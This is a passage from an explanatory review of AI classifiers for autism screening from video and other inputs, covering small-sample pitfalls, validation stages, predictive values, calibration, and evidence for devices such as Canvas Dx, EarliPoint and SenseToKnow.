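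This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is exploratory, because it comes from the same 40 children and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how the model had failed. With the larger model, even the cut-offs based on 47 children gave only 0.38, not significantly better than the original 0.30. Both corrections also require labelled, or at least recorded, children from the same setting, and pretraining was supposed to reduce the need for such children.

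The model seems to apply the scoring rules correctly when the evidence is clear, since the same prompt reached a kappa of 0.90 on short invented cases of this kind. It did less well on longer invented sessions with mixed behaviour. On items that depend on how often something happens, one atypical episode in four moved the expected score 42% to 45% of the way to the fully atypical value, whereas a simple average would have moved it 25%.

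### Studies with better results

Other teams reported higher accuracy in 2026, using very different numbers of labelled people. Li, Ruan and colleagues, in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, did no training. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* describes training Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro further on rated home videos. Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, in *ASD-FEAT*, built a dataset of infants and toddlers and used pretrained software to extract features such as gaze direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, trained a system called ASDchat on recordings from 27 sites in China.

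| System | Participants | Labels | Split | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 43 children: 12 autistic, 31 typical | Experts' rating of each clip | No training, all 43 tested | 86.0% accuracy, AUC 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned Gemini | 595 videos; test set of 49 autistic and 50 neurotypical children | Clinicians' ratings of 30 behaviours for training, recorded diagnosis for testing | 400 training, 96 validation and 99 test videos, separated by child | 76.8% accuracy, AUC 0.86 |
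| ASD-FEAT | 318 children, 54 autistic; 1,886 recordings | Best-estimate clinical diagnosis at each visit | Cross-validation, separated by child | 76.2% accuracy with automatic features, 81.3% with manual ones |
| ASDchat | 1,035 people aged 3 to 18: 350 autistic, 370 typical, 315 with other disorders | Recorded diagnosis | Five-part cross-validation, plus held-out sites | AUC 0.95 against typical children, 0.72 against other disorders |

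#### A model with no training

In the system built by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro turns a home video into a table of timed events, such as a child not turning when called. A second model, which is given only the table and the child's age, reduces the weight of behaviour that is normal at that age. A fixed formula then adds up the evidence, giving each behaviour a weight of ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)), with estimates based mostly on published research. Unusual eye contact, with an assumed sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80%, has a weight of ln(0.85/0.20), or 1.45. Social behaviours together can add at most 1.5 to the total, and a total of 1.5 or more is a positive result.

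The fixed formula sensibly avoids learning weights from 43 children and lets a clinician trace a result to particular moments in the video. Asking Gemini directly for a verdict gave 69.0% accuracy, below the 72.1% that calling every child typical would give. Adding four example videos did not help here either, and accuracy fell to 66.7%. The complete system classified 37 of the 43 children correctly.

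An accuracy of 37 out of 43 has a 95% interval of 73% to 93%, which is barely above the 72% that would come from labelling every child as not autistic. On average, the system identified fewer than eight of the 12 autistic children. The researchers had set its cut-off using an earlier run on the same children. When they reset it for each child using only the other children's results, accuracy fell to between 82.9% and 84.5%. Because the autistic children were older, age alone gave an AUC of 0.71.

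Repeating the same analysis also changed the labels of 16% to 37% of clips, depending on which of eight versions of the system the researchers used. The complete system was right in all three runs for 32 of the 43 children.

#### Four hundred rated videos

Fine-tuning means continuing a pretrained model's training on examples of a particular task. After fine-tuning, Gemini's agreement with clinicians on individual behaviours in the test videos rose from an average weighted kappa of 0.40 to 0.56. This is the best evidence here that a few hundred labelled videos can teach a pretrained model to rate behaviour more as clinicians do. It also fits the results of Lin and colleagues, who studied a few dozen children and did not retrain their model.

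Diagnosis also improved. When asked directly whether a child was autistic, the model identified 31 of the 49 autistic children, up from 16, but it also wrongly labelled ten of the 50 other children autistic, up from six. The 76.8% accuracy in the table comes from a different method, in which a random forest classified each child from Gemini's ratings. The researchers had trained that forest on 7,037 records of human ratings, so the result depends on far more labelled data than the 400 videos.

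They call the forest's performance with Gemini's ratings statistically equivalent to its performance with clinicians' ratings because the difference wasn't significant. A sample of 99 children is too small to support that claim. If the two versions disagreed about 20 of the children, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about ±9 percentage points.

The test videos came from the same three sources as the training videos: an American study, YouTube and hospitals in Bangladesh. Calling every American child autistic and all the others neurotypical would be right for 61 of the 99, or 62%, slightly better than Gemini's direct diagnoses before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system did clearly better, but some of its accuracy could still come from recognising the source. The test set also left out children with other conditions, although the full collection included 144 videos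 labelled neither autistic nor neurotypical.

#### Automatic and manual features

In ASD-FEAT, trained human coders' ratings of three-minute play sessions gave an AUC of 0.88, and automatic coding of the same sessions gave 0.82. Replacing one human-coded behaviour with its automatic version made almost no difference, but replacing all of them lowered the AUC. Errors build up because the software counts a smile as social only if it also detects the child looking at the adult's face at about the same time.

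Neither accuracy figure is very informative alone, because only about 7% of the recordings are labeled "autistic". Always answering "not autistic" would be right about 93% of the time. Balanced accuracy is 81% with manual features and 73% with automatic ones.

Age is one of the classifier's inputs and accounts for much of its performance. No recording from a 6- or 9-month visit is labelled "autistic", compared with 17% of those from 36 months. Based on the published counts, ranking recordings by age alone would give an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the automatic system. In a subset of 118 children seen at 18 to 36 months, where age predicts the label less well, the AUC was 0.69 with automatic features and 0.83 with human coding. The subset is small, but it suggests that the gap between software and human coders is larger than the main results imply.

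#### More than a thousand participants

ASDchat has the best result for distinguishing autistic children from typically developing children, but it also used the most labelled participants. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned its visual component on their own recordings, so its result doesn't show that a few dozen participants are enough.

On the same participants, the system had an AUC of 0.95 when built on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.86 when built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This offers some support for the value of pretraining, since a better starting model apparently improved the results without more data. However, how well each model suited the training procedure could explain part of the gap.

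The AUC fell to 0.72 when the comparison group had other developmental disorders. It was 0.96 on sites kept out of training, but that test included only autistic and typically developing children. Some sites had only one of those groups, so Chen and colleagues combined sites until each test set had both. Within a combined set, diagnosis can still be correlated with the original site, so a model could score well by recognising the site instead of autism. They blacked out the background and removed colour, which should make sites harder to recognise, but the participants and the way adults played with them may still have differed between sites.

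### Altered and artificial recordings

Data augmentation is another way to get more from a small sample. Researchers add altered copies of their recordings to the training set, for example by mirroring, cropping or slightly speeding up the video. Mirrored copies train a network to ignore which side of the table a child sits on, which might otherwise require recordings of more children.

Changes made to augment training videos have to leave their labels correct. Playing a video at half speed turns three hand flaps a second into one and a half, and reordering the frames can destroy the movement. Mondal and Washington list both among the usual augmentation techniques, and note that nobody had established how well such techniques work on clinical video of behaviour.

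Making ten altered copies of each of 20 recordings doesn't add any people, so it gives no new information about how autistic people differ from one another. *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (2026), a study of movement in virtual reality, similarly argues that conventional augmentation can make a classifier more robust but doesn't increase the number of behavioural patterns in the dataset.

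Liaqat and colleagues used a method called SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between real ones. If a and b are the features of two similar autistic examples, a new one is

a + t(b − a)

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. If one child looks at the adult's face 10% of the time and the other 20%, the artificial child will fall somewhere between. SMOTE keeps a classifier from neglecting the smaller group, but it can't produce an autistic child who looks at faces 40% of the time if no child in the sample does.

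Generative models can create whole images or videos and may bring in knowledge from their own pretraining, but results vary by field. In *Echo-Path* (2025), adding artificial heart ultrasound videos to real ones improved classification of real test videos. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited gains on images of injuries, and its artificial images were easier to separate into classes than real ones. Artificial autism videos might also be too easy to classify, with many showing obvious hand-flapping and few showing children who are hard to diagnose.

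Artificial recordings don't belong in the test set, even if they help in training. When a classifier correctly labels 500 artificial children, its labels match those assigned by the program that generated them. This doesn't narrow the confidence interval for its accuracy on real children.

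## The evidence needed before clinical use

A clinician considering an autism classifier wants to know how often it will be right about new patients. Finding out takes several kinds of study, each of which can reveal problems that the simpler ones miss. Cross-validation on a few dozen participants can't establish this, however carefully researchers do it.

### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What the researchers do | What it can show |
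|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Train and test on different parts of one sample | Whether the features predict the label in people like these, recorded in this way |
| External validation | Run the finished, unchanged model on participants from another place or time | Whether accuracy holds up with new cameras, examiners and families |
| Prospective diagnostic study | Run the unchanged model on everyone referred to a clinic, while specialists diagnose them without seeing its output | Accuracy for the people who would use it |
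| Impact study | Compare care with and without the tool | Whether children get the right diagnosis or help sooner |

Almost all the classifiers discussed so far have only had internal validation, and performance can drop sharply when a model is then tested in clinics. The AUC of the questionnaire model by Abbas and colleagues, for example, fell from 0.97 in cross-validation to 0.68 in clinics.

External validation requires keeping both the model and its threshold unchanged. If a hospital raises the threshold because it finds too many false alarms, the change may be sensible, but the hospital then needs to test the adjusted version on new participants.

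Performance often falls from one study to the next, as it did for EarliPoint, a device that tracks young children's eyes while they watch videos of social scenes. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports two studies of the device, with 1,089 children in total. Sensitivity was 81.9% and specificity 89.9% in the first study, compared with 80.6% and 82.3% in the second. *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), a later study at six specialist centres, reports 71.0% and 80.7%. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from 86% to 81% and then to 76%. Differences between the children may explain part of the decline.

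A prospective study should include consecutive referrals, meaning everyone the clinic would normally assess, in the order they arrive, so that researchers can't favour clear-cut cases, even by accident. The specialists must diagnose the children without seeing the classifier's output, because it could sway them. In *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, a study of 28 consecutive children in a Washington hospital clinic, the specialists could see the Canvas Dx result before making a diagnosis. The device's result matched their diagnosis for 20 of the 22 children who got a result, but it is unclear how much the results influenced those diagnoses.

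Even an accurate classifier may not improve care. One clinician in the hospital study said that Canvas Dx confirmed their impression of a child but didn't necessarily change the diagnosis. An impact study would ideally assign clinics at random to use the tool or carry on as before, then compare waiting times, wrong diagnoses and the help children received. Among studies of the tools discussed below, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* comes closest to this design. It followed the use of Canvas Dx in primary care, where children were diagnosed several months sooner than at nearby specialist centres, according to the hospital researchers' summary. But the study was observational, so part of the difference may be because the services see different children.

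### What a positive result means

The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of the children tested who are autistic:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The classifier by Kojovic and colleagues had a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 76.5%. If it were used on 1,000 children and half were autistic, it would correctly flag about 426 children and wrongly flag 118, so 78% of its positive results would be right. If only 3% were autistic, it would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 228, so only 10% would be right. The second case resembles screening all children, since one in 31 US eight-year-olds is diagnosed with autism (Sohl, 2025).

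| Share of children who are autistic | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 29% | 98% |
| 30% | 61% | 92% |
| 50% | 78% | 84% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |

Telling every family "not autistic" would be right 97% of the time, so the 99% in the first row is only a small improvement. At a prevalence of 3%, the classifier would need a specificity of about 97% for half of its positive results to be right. The table also uses the same specificity for every setting, but the spectrum effect makes it likely to vary.

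Published predictive values are easy to misread for the same reason. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues tested the tablet app SenseToKnow on 475 toddlers and reported a positive predictive value of 40.6%. They compared this favourably with the 14.6% reported for the M-CHAT questionnaire in a study of more than 25,000 children.

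The app's predictive value of 40.6% excludes 98 toddlers who had a developmental or language delay without autism. Including them lowers it to 32.5%. Autism was also much more common in this sample than among toddlers in general. The researchers calculated that at a prevalence of 2%, the app's predictive value would be 8.8%, below the questionnaire's 14.6%. The app may still be the better screening tool, because the questionnaire found only 39% of the autistic children in that large study.

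### Calibration

A classifier that gives probabilities needs evidence of good calibration as well as a high AUC. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often children turn out to be autistic. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every child's probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but probabilities that had been well calibrated would now be too low.

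Moving a classifier to a new setting can have a similar effect. Suppose researchers train it on a sample in which half the children are autistic, and it gives one child an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. Among children of whom 3% are autistic, the correct odds are

4 × (0.03/0.97) / (0.5/0.5) = 0.124

which is a probability of 11%. Every child's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct, but a parent told "80%" has been seriously misled.

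Overfitting causes a different error by making the probabilities too extreme. A model trained on 40 children may give chances of 95% and 5% when the right values are 80% and 20%. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope, which compares the correct log-odds with the predicted ones. Here the slope is ln(4)/ln(19), or 0.47, when it should be 1. Researchers can correct both errors with data from the new setting if they hold back some participants to check the correction.

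Canvas Dx shows why the setting matters even when a device gives only categories. When it can't give a positive or negative result, it reports a low, moderate or high likelihood of autism. Among the 261 children used to set these categories, 5% of those rated low, 25% of those rated moderate and 35% of those rated high were autistic, compared with 26.8% of the whole group. In the Washington clinic, 68% of the children were autistic. By the calculation above, a child rated high there would have about a 76% chance of being autistic, so a clinician who relied on the original 35% would greatly underestimate the likelihood of autism. This assumes that the device performs the same way in both groups. It may not, since only two of the six children without a definite result in Washington were autistic, but six children are too few to tell.

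### How withholding results raises accuracy

A classifier is usually least reliable for people whose scores are near the threshold, so giving them no result raises its accuracy among those who do get one.

| Scores that get no result | Children without a result | Accuracy among the rest | Share of all children who get a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% | 91% | 69% |
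| 0 to 2 | 48% | 96% | 50% |

The classifier itself does not improve between the first row and the last. Withholding results can still be a good idea, because "we can't tell" is better than a confident mistake, but the accuracy of the remaining results means little unless the researchers also report how many children got no result.

Accuracy also rises in real data when children with less consistent classifications are excluded. Perochon and colleagues trained their model 1,000 times and measured how consistently it classified each child. Among all 377 autistic and neurotypical toddlers, sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity was 80.8%. Among the 251 with the most consistent classifications, sensitivity was 91.4% and specificity was 93.1%, but these figures leave out a third of the children.

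Canvas Dx combines a parent's answers, a clinician's answers and trained analysts' ratings of two home videos. Its main study, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*, compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses for 425 children.

| Device result | Autistic | Another condition | Neurotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 |
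| None | 58 | 206 | 26 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 |

Among the 135 children who got a result, sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity was 78.9%. The other 290 (68%) got none. The device gave a result for 52% of autistic children but only 22% of children with another condition, the group clinicians most need to distinguish from autistic children.

The researchers also state that without the option of withholding results, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. Those figures count every withheld result as a mistake, which is too harsh, since guessing at random for the 290 children whose results were withheld would raise them to about 75% and 57%. The researchers' figures are more useful for describing what families received, which was a correct answer for about half of the autistic children and fewer than a fifth of the others.

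The children with missing results weren't clearly the ones specialists found difficult to diagnose. Among autistic children, the diagnosing specialist was completely certain about 71% of those with a positive result and 64% of those with no result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Three tools that went further

Canvas Dx, EarliPoint and SenseToKnow have all been tested on hundreds of children, but none is quite the kind of classifier most small studies build. Canvas Dx uses human ratings of videos, and EarliPoint uses a dedicated eye tracker. SenseToKnow comes closest because it analyses ordinary video from a tablet's camera, but it also uses touches on the screen.

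| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint, first main study | EarliPoint, current version | SenseToKnow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 425 | 475 | 812 | 475 |
| Age in months | 18 to 72 | 16 to 30 | 16 to 95 | 17 to 36 |
| Autistic | 29% | 47% | 49% | 10% |
| Reference standard | Specialist diagnosis, reviewed by a second specialist | Expert diagnosis | Expert diagnosis, certain cases only | Full assessment if there were concerns, otherwise medical records |
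| Sensitivity | 98.4% | 71.0% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Specificity | 78.9% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Left without a result | 68% | 5% of those enrolled | 17% | None of those analysed |
| Stage reached | Prospective study | Prospective study | Prospective study | Internal validation |
| US status | Authorised 2021, new clearance 2025 | Cleared 2022 | Cleared March 2026 | Not authorised by May 2026 |

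The status row draws on Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*. They searched FDA records up to 14 May 2026 and found only two authorised aids for diagnosing autism, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. Canvas Dx was the first of its kind, so it went through the FDA's route for new types of device. Later devices need only "clearance", which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Albitar and colleagues advise clinicians to treat authorisation as permission to sell a product and to judge the evidence for its effectiveness separately.

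#### Canvas Dx

The main study's strengths were that it recruited children with developmental concerns at 14 sites in six states and that the specialists didn't know the device's result. The second specialist disagreed with the first on 21% of the children, which shows how hard it is to establish the reference standard.

Only 425 of the 711 children enrolled completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. The researchers, some of whom worked for the device's maker, Cognoa, found that the children who finished were similar in age, sex and background to everyone enrolled. Specificity was 67% for children under three and 88% for older ones, so false alarms were more common at the ages when parents most want an early answer.

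The version now on sale differs from the one tested in the main study. According to Sollis and colleagues, Cognoa adjusted the thresholds in 2023 so that more children would get a definite result. That may be one reason why 79% of the children in the Washington clinic got one, compared with 32% in the main study, though autism was also far more common at the clinic. Innolitics (2025), a firm that republishes FDA records, reports that the device received a further clearance on 11 April 2025 and that Cognoa submitted no new clinical testing for it. The clearance includes a plan under which the company may retrain the model and change its thresholds, according to Innolitics. The 68% and 98.4% figures therefore describe an earlier version and are only a partial guide to what a family would experience today.

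#### EarliPoint

The first main study enrolled 499 children and got a usable measurement from 475. Specialists were certain of their diagnosis for 335 of them, and for those children sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity was 85.4%. Subtracting the FDA's (2025) published counts for these 335 from its counts for all 475 gives the results for the other 140, whose diagnoses were less certain. Among them, the device correctly classified 40 of the 71 autistic children (56%) and 47 of the 69 others (68%), a balanced accuracy of 62%. The device was therefore less accurate for the children on whom a clinic would most want a second opinion. However, some of its apparent errors may have been the specialists' errors.

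On 5 March 2026, the FDA cleared a version of EarliPoint for children up to 95 months old (FDA, 2026). The new version reports scores just above the cut-off for autism as "borderline" instead of negative. The company's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), gives results with and without this change for the 812 children whose diagnosis was certain.

| Borderline scores | Autistic, correct | Non-autistic, correct |
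|---|---|---|
| Counted as negative | 272 of 394 (69.0%) | 355 of 418 (84.9%) |
| Left out | 272 of 339 (80.2%) | 274 of 337 (81.3%) |

Leaving out the 136 borderline scores raised sensitivity by 11 points, although the device identified no more autistic children. Those scores had all previously counted as negative, so excluding them removed 55 missed autistic children and 81 correct negatives from the calculation. The figures of 80.2% and 81.3% also leave out 252 children with an uncertain diagnosis, so they describe 676 of the 1,064 children in the two studies.

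For children over 30 months, a negative result is weaker evidence against autism than the summary suggests. The summary reports a likelihood ratio of 0.18 for both age groups, meaning that negative results are 0.18 times as common in autistic children as in others. Its own counts give 0.18 for the younger group but 0.33 for the older group, so the 0.18 reported for older children looks like a copying mistake. Of the 178 older children with a negative result, 46 were autistic.

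The permitted setting also widened in 2025 when, without a new clinical study, the device was cleared for use outside specialist developmental centres. At the six centres in the first main study, 47% of the children were autistic and 76% of positive results were correct. If 29% were autistic, as in the Canvas Dx study, about 60% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

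#### SenseToKnow

Perochon and colleagues enrolled toddlers consecutively at routine check-ups in four primary care clinics, which gave them a realistic sample for a screening tool and a better one than most studies have. But they both trained and tested the model on these toddlers, using nested cross-validation, so the result is still internal validation. They also chose the threshold from the same results, which may have raised the reported accuracy slightly. The sensitivity was 81.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 90% because the sample included 49 autistic children.

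Children got a full assessment only if they scored high on a questionnaire or if a parent or doctor had concerns. For the others, the researchers checked medical records up to the age of four. A child whose autism nobody had noticed by then would count as neurotypical, and if the app also missed it, the study would record the app's result as correct.

This also complicates the researchers' best result, an AUC of 0.97 from combining the app with the M-CHAT questionnaire. A high M-CHAT score was one of the ways children qualified for the diagnostic assessment, so the questionnaire affected which children could be diagnosed as autistic.

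Sensitivity was similar across ethnic groups, but specificity was 54% for Black children and 83% for White children. Only 28 neurotypical Black children took part, so the true specificity for Black children could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Even at 70%, Black families would get false alarms much more often than White families, and the researchers are right to want larger samples.

### Motor imitation

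A newer system from the University of Pennsylvania and the Kennedy Krieger Institute measures how well a child copies movements. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes its latest version, CAMI-2DNet, which needs only ordinary video. In a study of 183 children aged 6 to 13, its accuracy was 80% to 85%, according to 6abc's *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026). The news report omits the number of autistic children and how the researchers tested the model, so readers have no baseline for judging the accuracy.

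This evidence suggests that the system is at the internal validation stage. The researchers plan to test it on more people, including adults. One of them told 6abc that the AI is trained to ignore camera position and lighting, which is a sensible aim. They could check whether they have achieved it by training a classifier on the background alone.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Three guidelines cover most of what a reader needs to know about a study. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers who follow it describe where their participants came from, justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

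STARD-AI (2025) covers what researchers should report when they compare an AI test with a reference standard, including how they collected and divided the data, who was blinded to what, and how they handled inconclusive results. They should also consider whether the test works less well for some groups. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for judging studies. It has separate questions about how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it, covering the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. Neither guideline sets a minimum accuracy, and a poor study can still meet all the reporting requirements.

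Innolitics lists the FDA's legally binding conditions for autism diagnosis aids. A company must test the device under the expected conditions of use and report its sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values against a reference diagnosis. It must also analyse hazards, describe the algorithm in detail, assess cybersecurity and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. On the label, the company must explain how it chose the cut-offs and state that the device isn't for use as a stand-alone diagnostic.

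These conditions don't set a minimum accuracy either, but the FDA can agree on one with a company. For Canvas Dx, the targets were a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. Cognoa then searched for thresholds that met them, letting the share of children without a result vary. A company can usually reach such targets by withholding more results, so the targets would be more meaningful with a limit on the share of children who get no result.

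The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices in general recommends test data that are independent of the training data, and results for relevant subgroups. Under the agency's guidance on planned changes, companies should specify in advance what they may alter and how they will test it. Monitoring after release can reveal a drop in performance. Cognoa has specialists judge the same questionnaires and videos that its device used, without seeing the device's result. But the specialists don't meet the child, so they may miss anything the questionnaires and videos don't show.

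### A checklist for a video classifier

Most of these requirements are general. For a video classifier, they come down to a few things that a reader can look for in a paper:

- The researchers kept all recordings of a participant on the same side of every split, and chose features and settings without the test participants.
- They report how well a classifier does with no person to look at, using only the empty background, the file details or the recording length, and how well age and sex do alone.
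- They fixed the model and threshold, then tested them at several sites that supplied no training data. Each site had both autistic and non-autistic participants.
- The test included everyone referred, with language delay, ADHD and anxiety among the non-autistic participants.
- Specialists diagnosed every participant independently of the classifier, using more than the recorded session.
- A table gives the number of participants with each result and diagnosis, including failed recordings, withheld results and uncertain diagnoses.
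- Results appear separately for each sex, age band, ethnic group and language level, with confidence intervals.
- The paper gives predictive values for the intended setting and, if the classifier reports probabilities, a check of calibration.

A team with 40 participants can do the first two checks and publish the table of results at almost no cost. Only the tests at other sites and the independent diagnoses are expensive, and there is little reason to pay for them if a classifier predicts the diagnosis as well from footage of the empty room as from footage of the child.

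### The cost of waiting for evidence

One objection to requiring more evidence is that families already wait a long time for a diagnosis. The Washington clinic had a wait of more than 12 months when it tried Canvas Dx, and a child who waits a year may miss help at an age when it could do the most good. The alternative to an imperfect classifier is often no answer. False alarms can also be less harmful than they sound. All 15 children whom Canvas Dx wrongly classified as autistic in its main study had another developmental or behavioural condition, and the researchers argue that they could benefit from similar early help.

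Long waits for diagnosis are a good reason to do the studies quickly, but a weaker reason to skip them. EarliPoint's first main study enrolled its 499 children in about 14 months, and the Canvas Dx study ran for less than a year. A clinic with a long waiting list already has the participants it needs. Without making any child wait longer, it can film families when they join the list, run the classifier without showing anyone the result, and compare that result with the diagnosis each child eventually gets.

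A tool that isn't accurate enough can also lengthen the queue. The next table applies published figures to 10,000 toddlers, 200 of them autistic. The questionnaire's figures come from routine care and the app's from cross-validation.

| Screening tool | Autistic toddlers flagged | Other toddlers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT | 78 | 490 |
| SenseToKnow | 163 | 1,911 |

The app would find 85 more autistic children and flag 1,421 more who aren't autistic, or about 17 for each extra autistic child found. Assessing those 1,421 children would take more than 16,000 hours of professional time, at the NHS average of 11.5 hours for a full assessment. Finding the 85 children might justify that time where clinics have spare capacity, or if a quick second check came before the full assessment. Where families already wait a year, the extra assessments would make other autistic children wait longer.

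The evidence needed depends on what happens after a mistake. If a clinic uses a classifier only to decide whom to see first, a false negative delays a child's assessment, and the clinic can limit the delay by setting a maximum wait. External validation and a check for large differences between groups might be enough for a supervised trial of this use. If a negative result takes a child off the waiting list, the family may not come back for years. That use should require a prospective study of children like those the clinic sees, in which specialists make their diagnoses without seeing the classifier's results.
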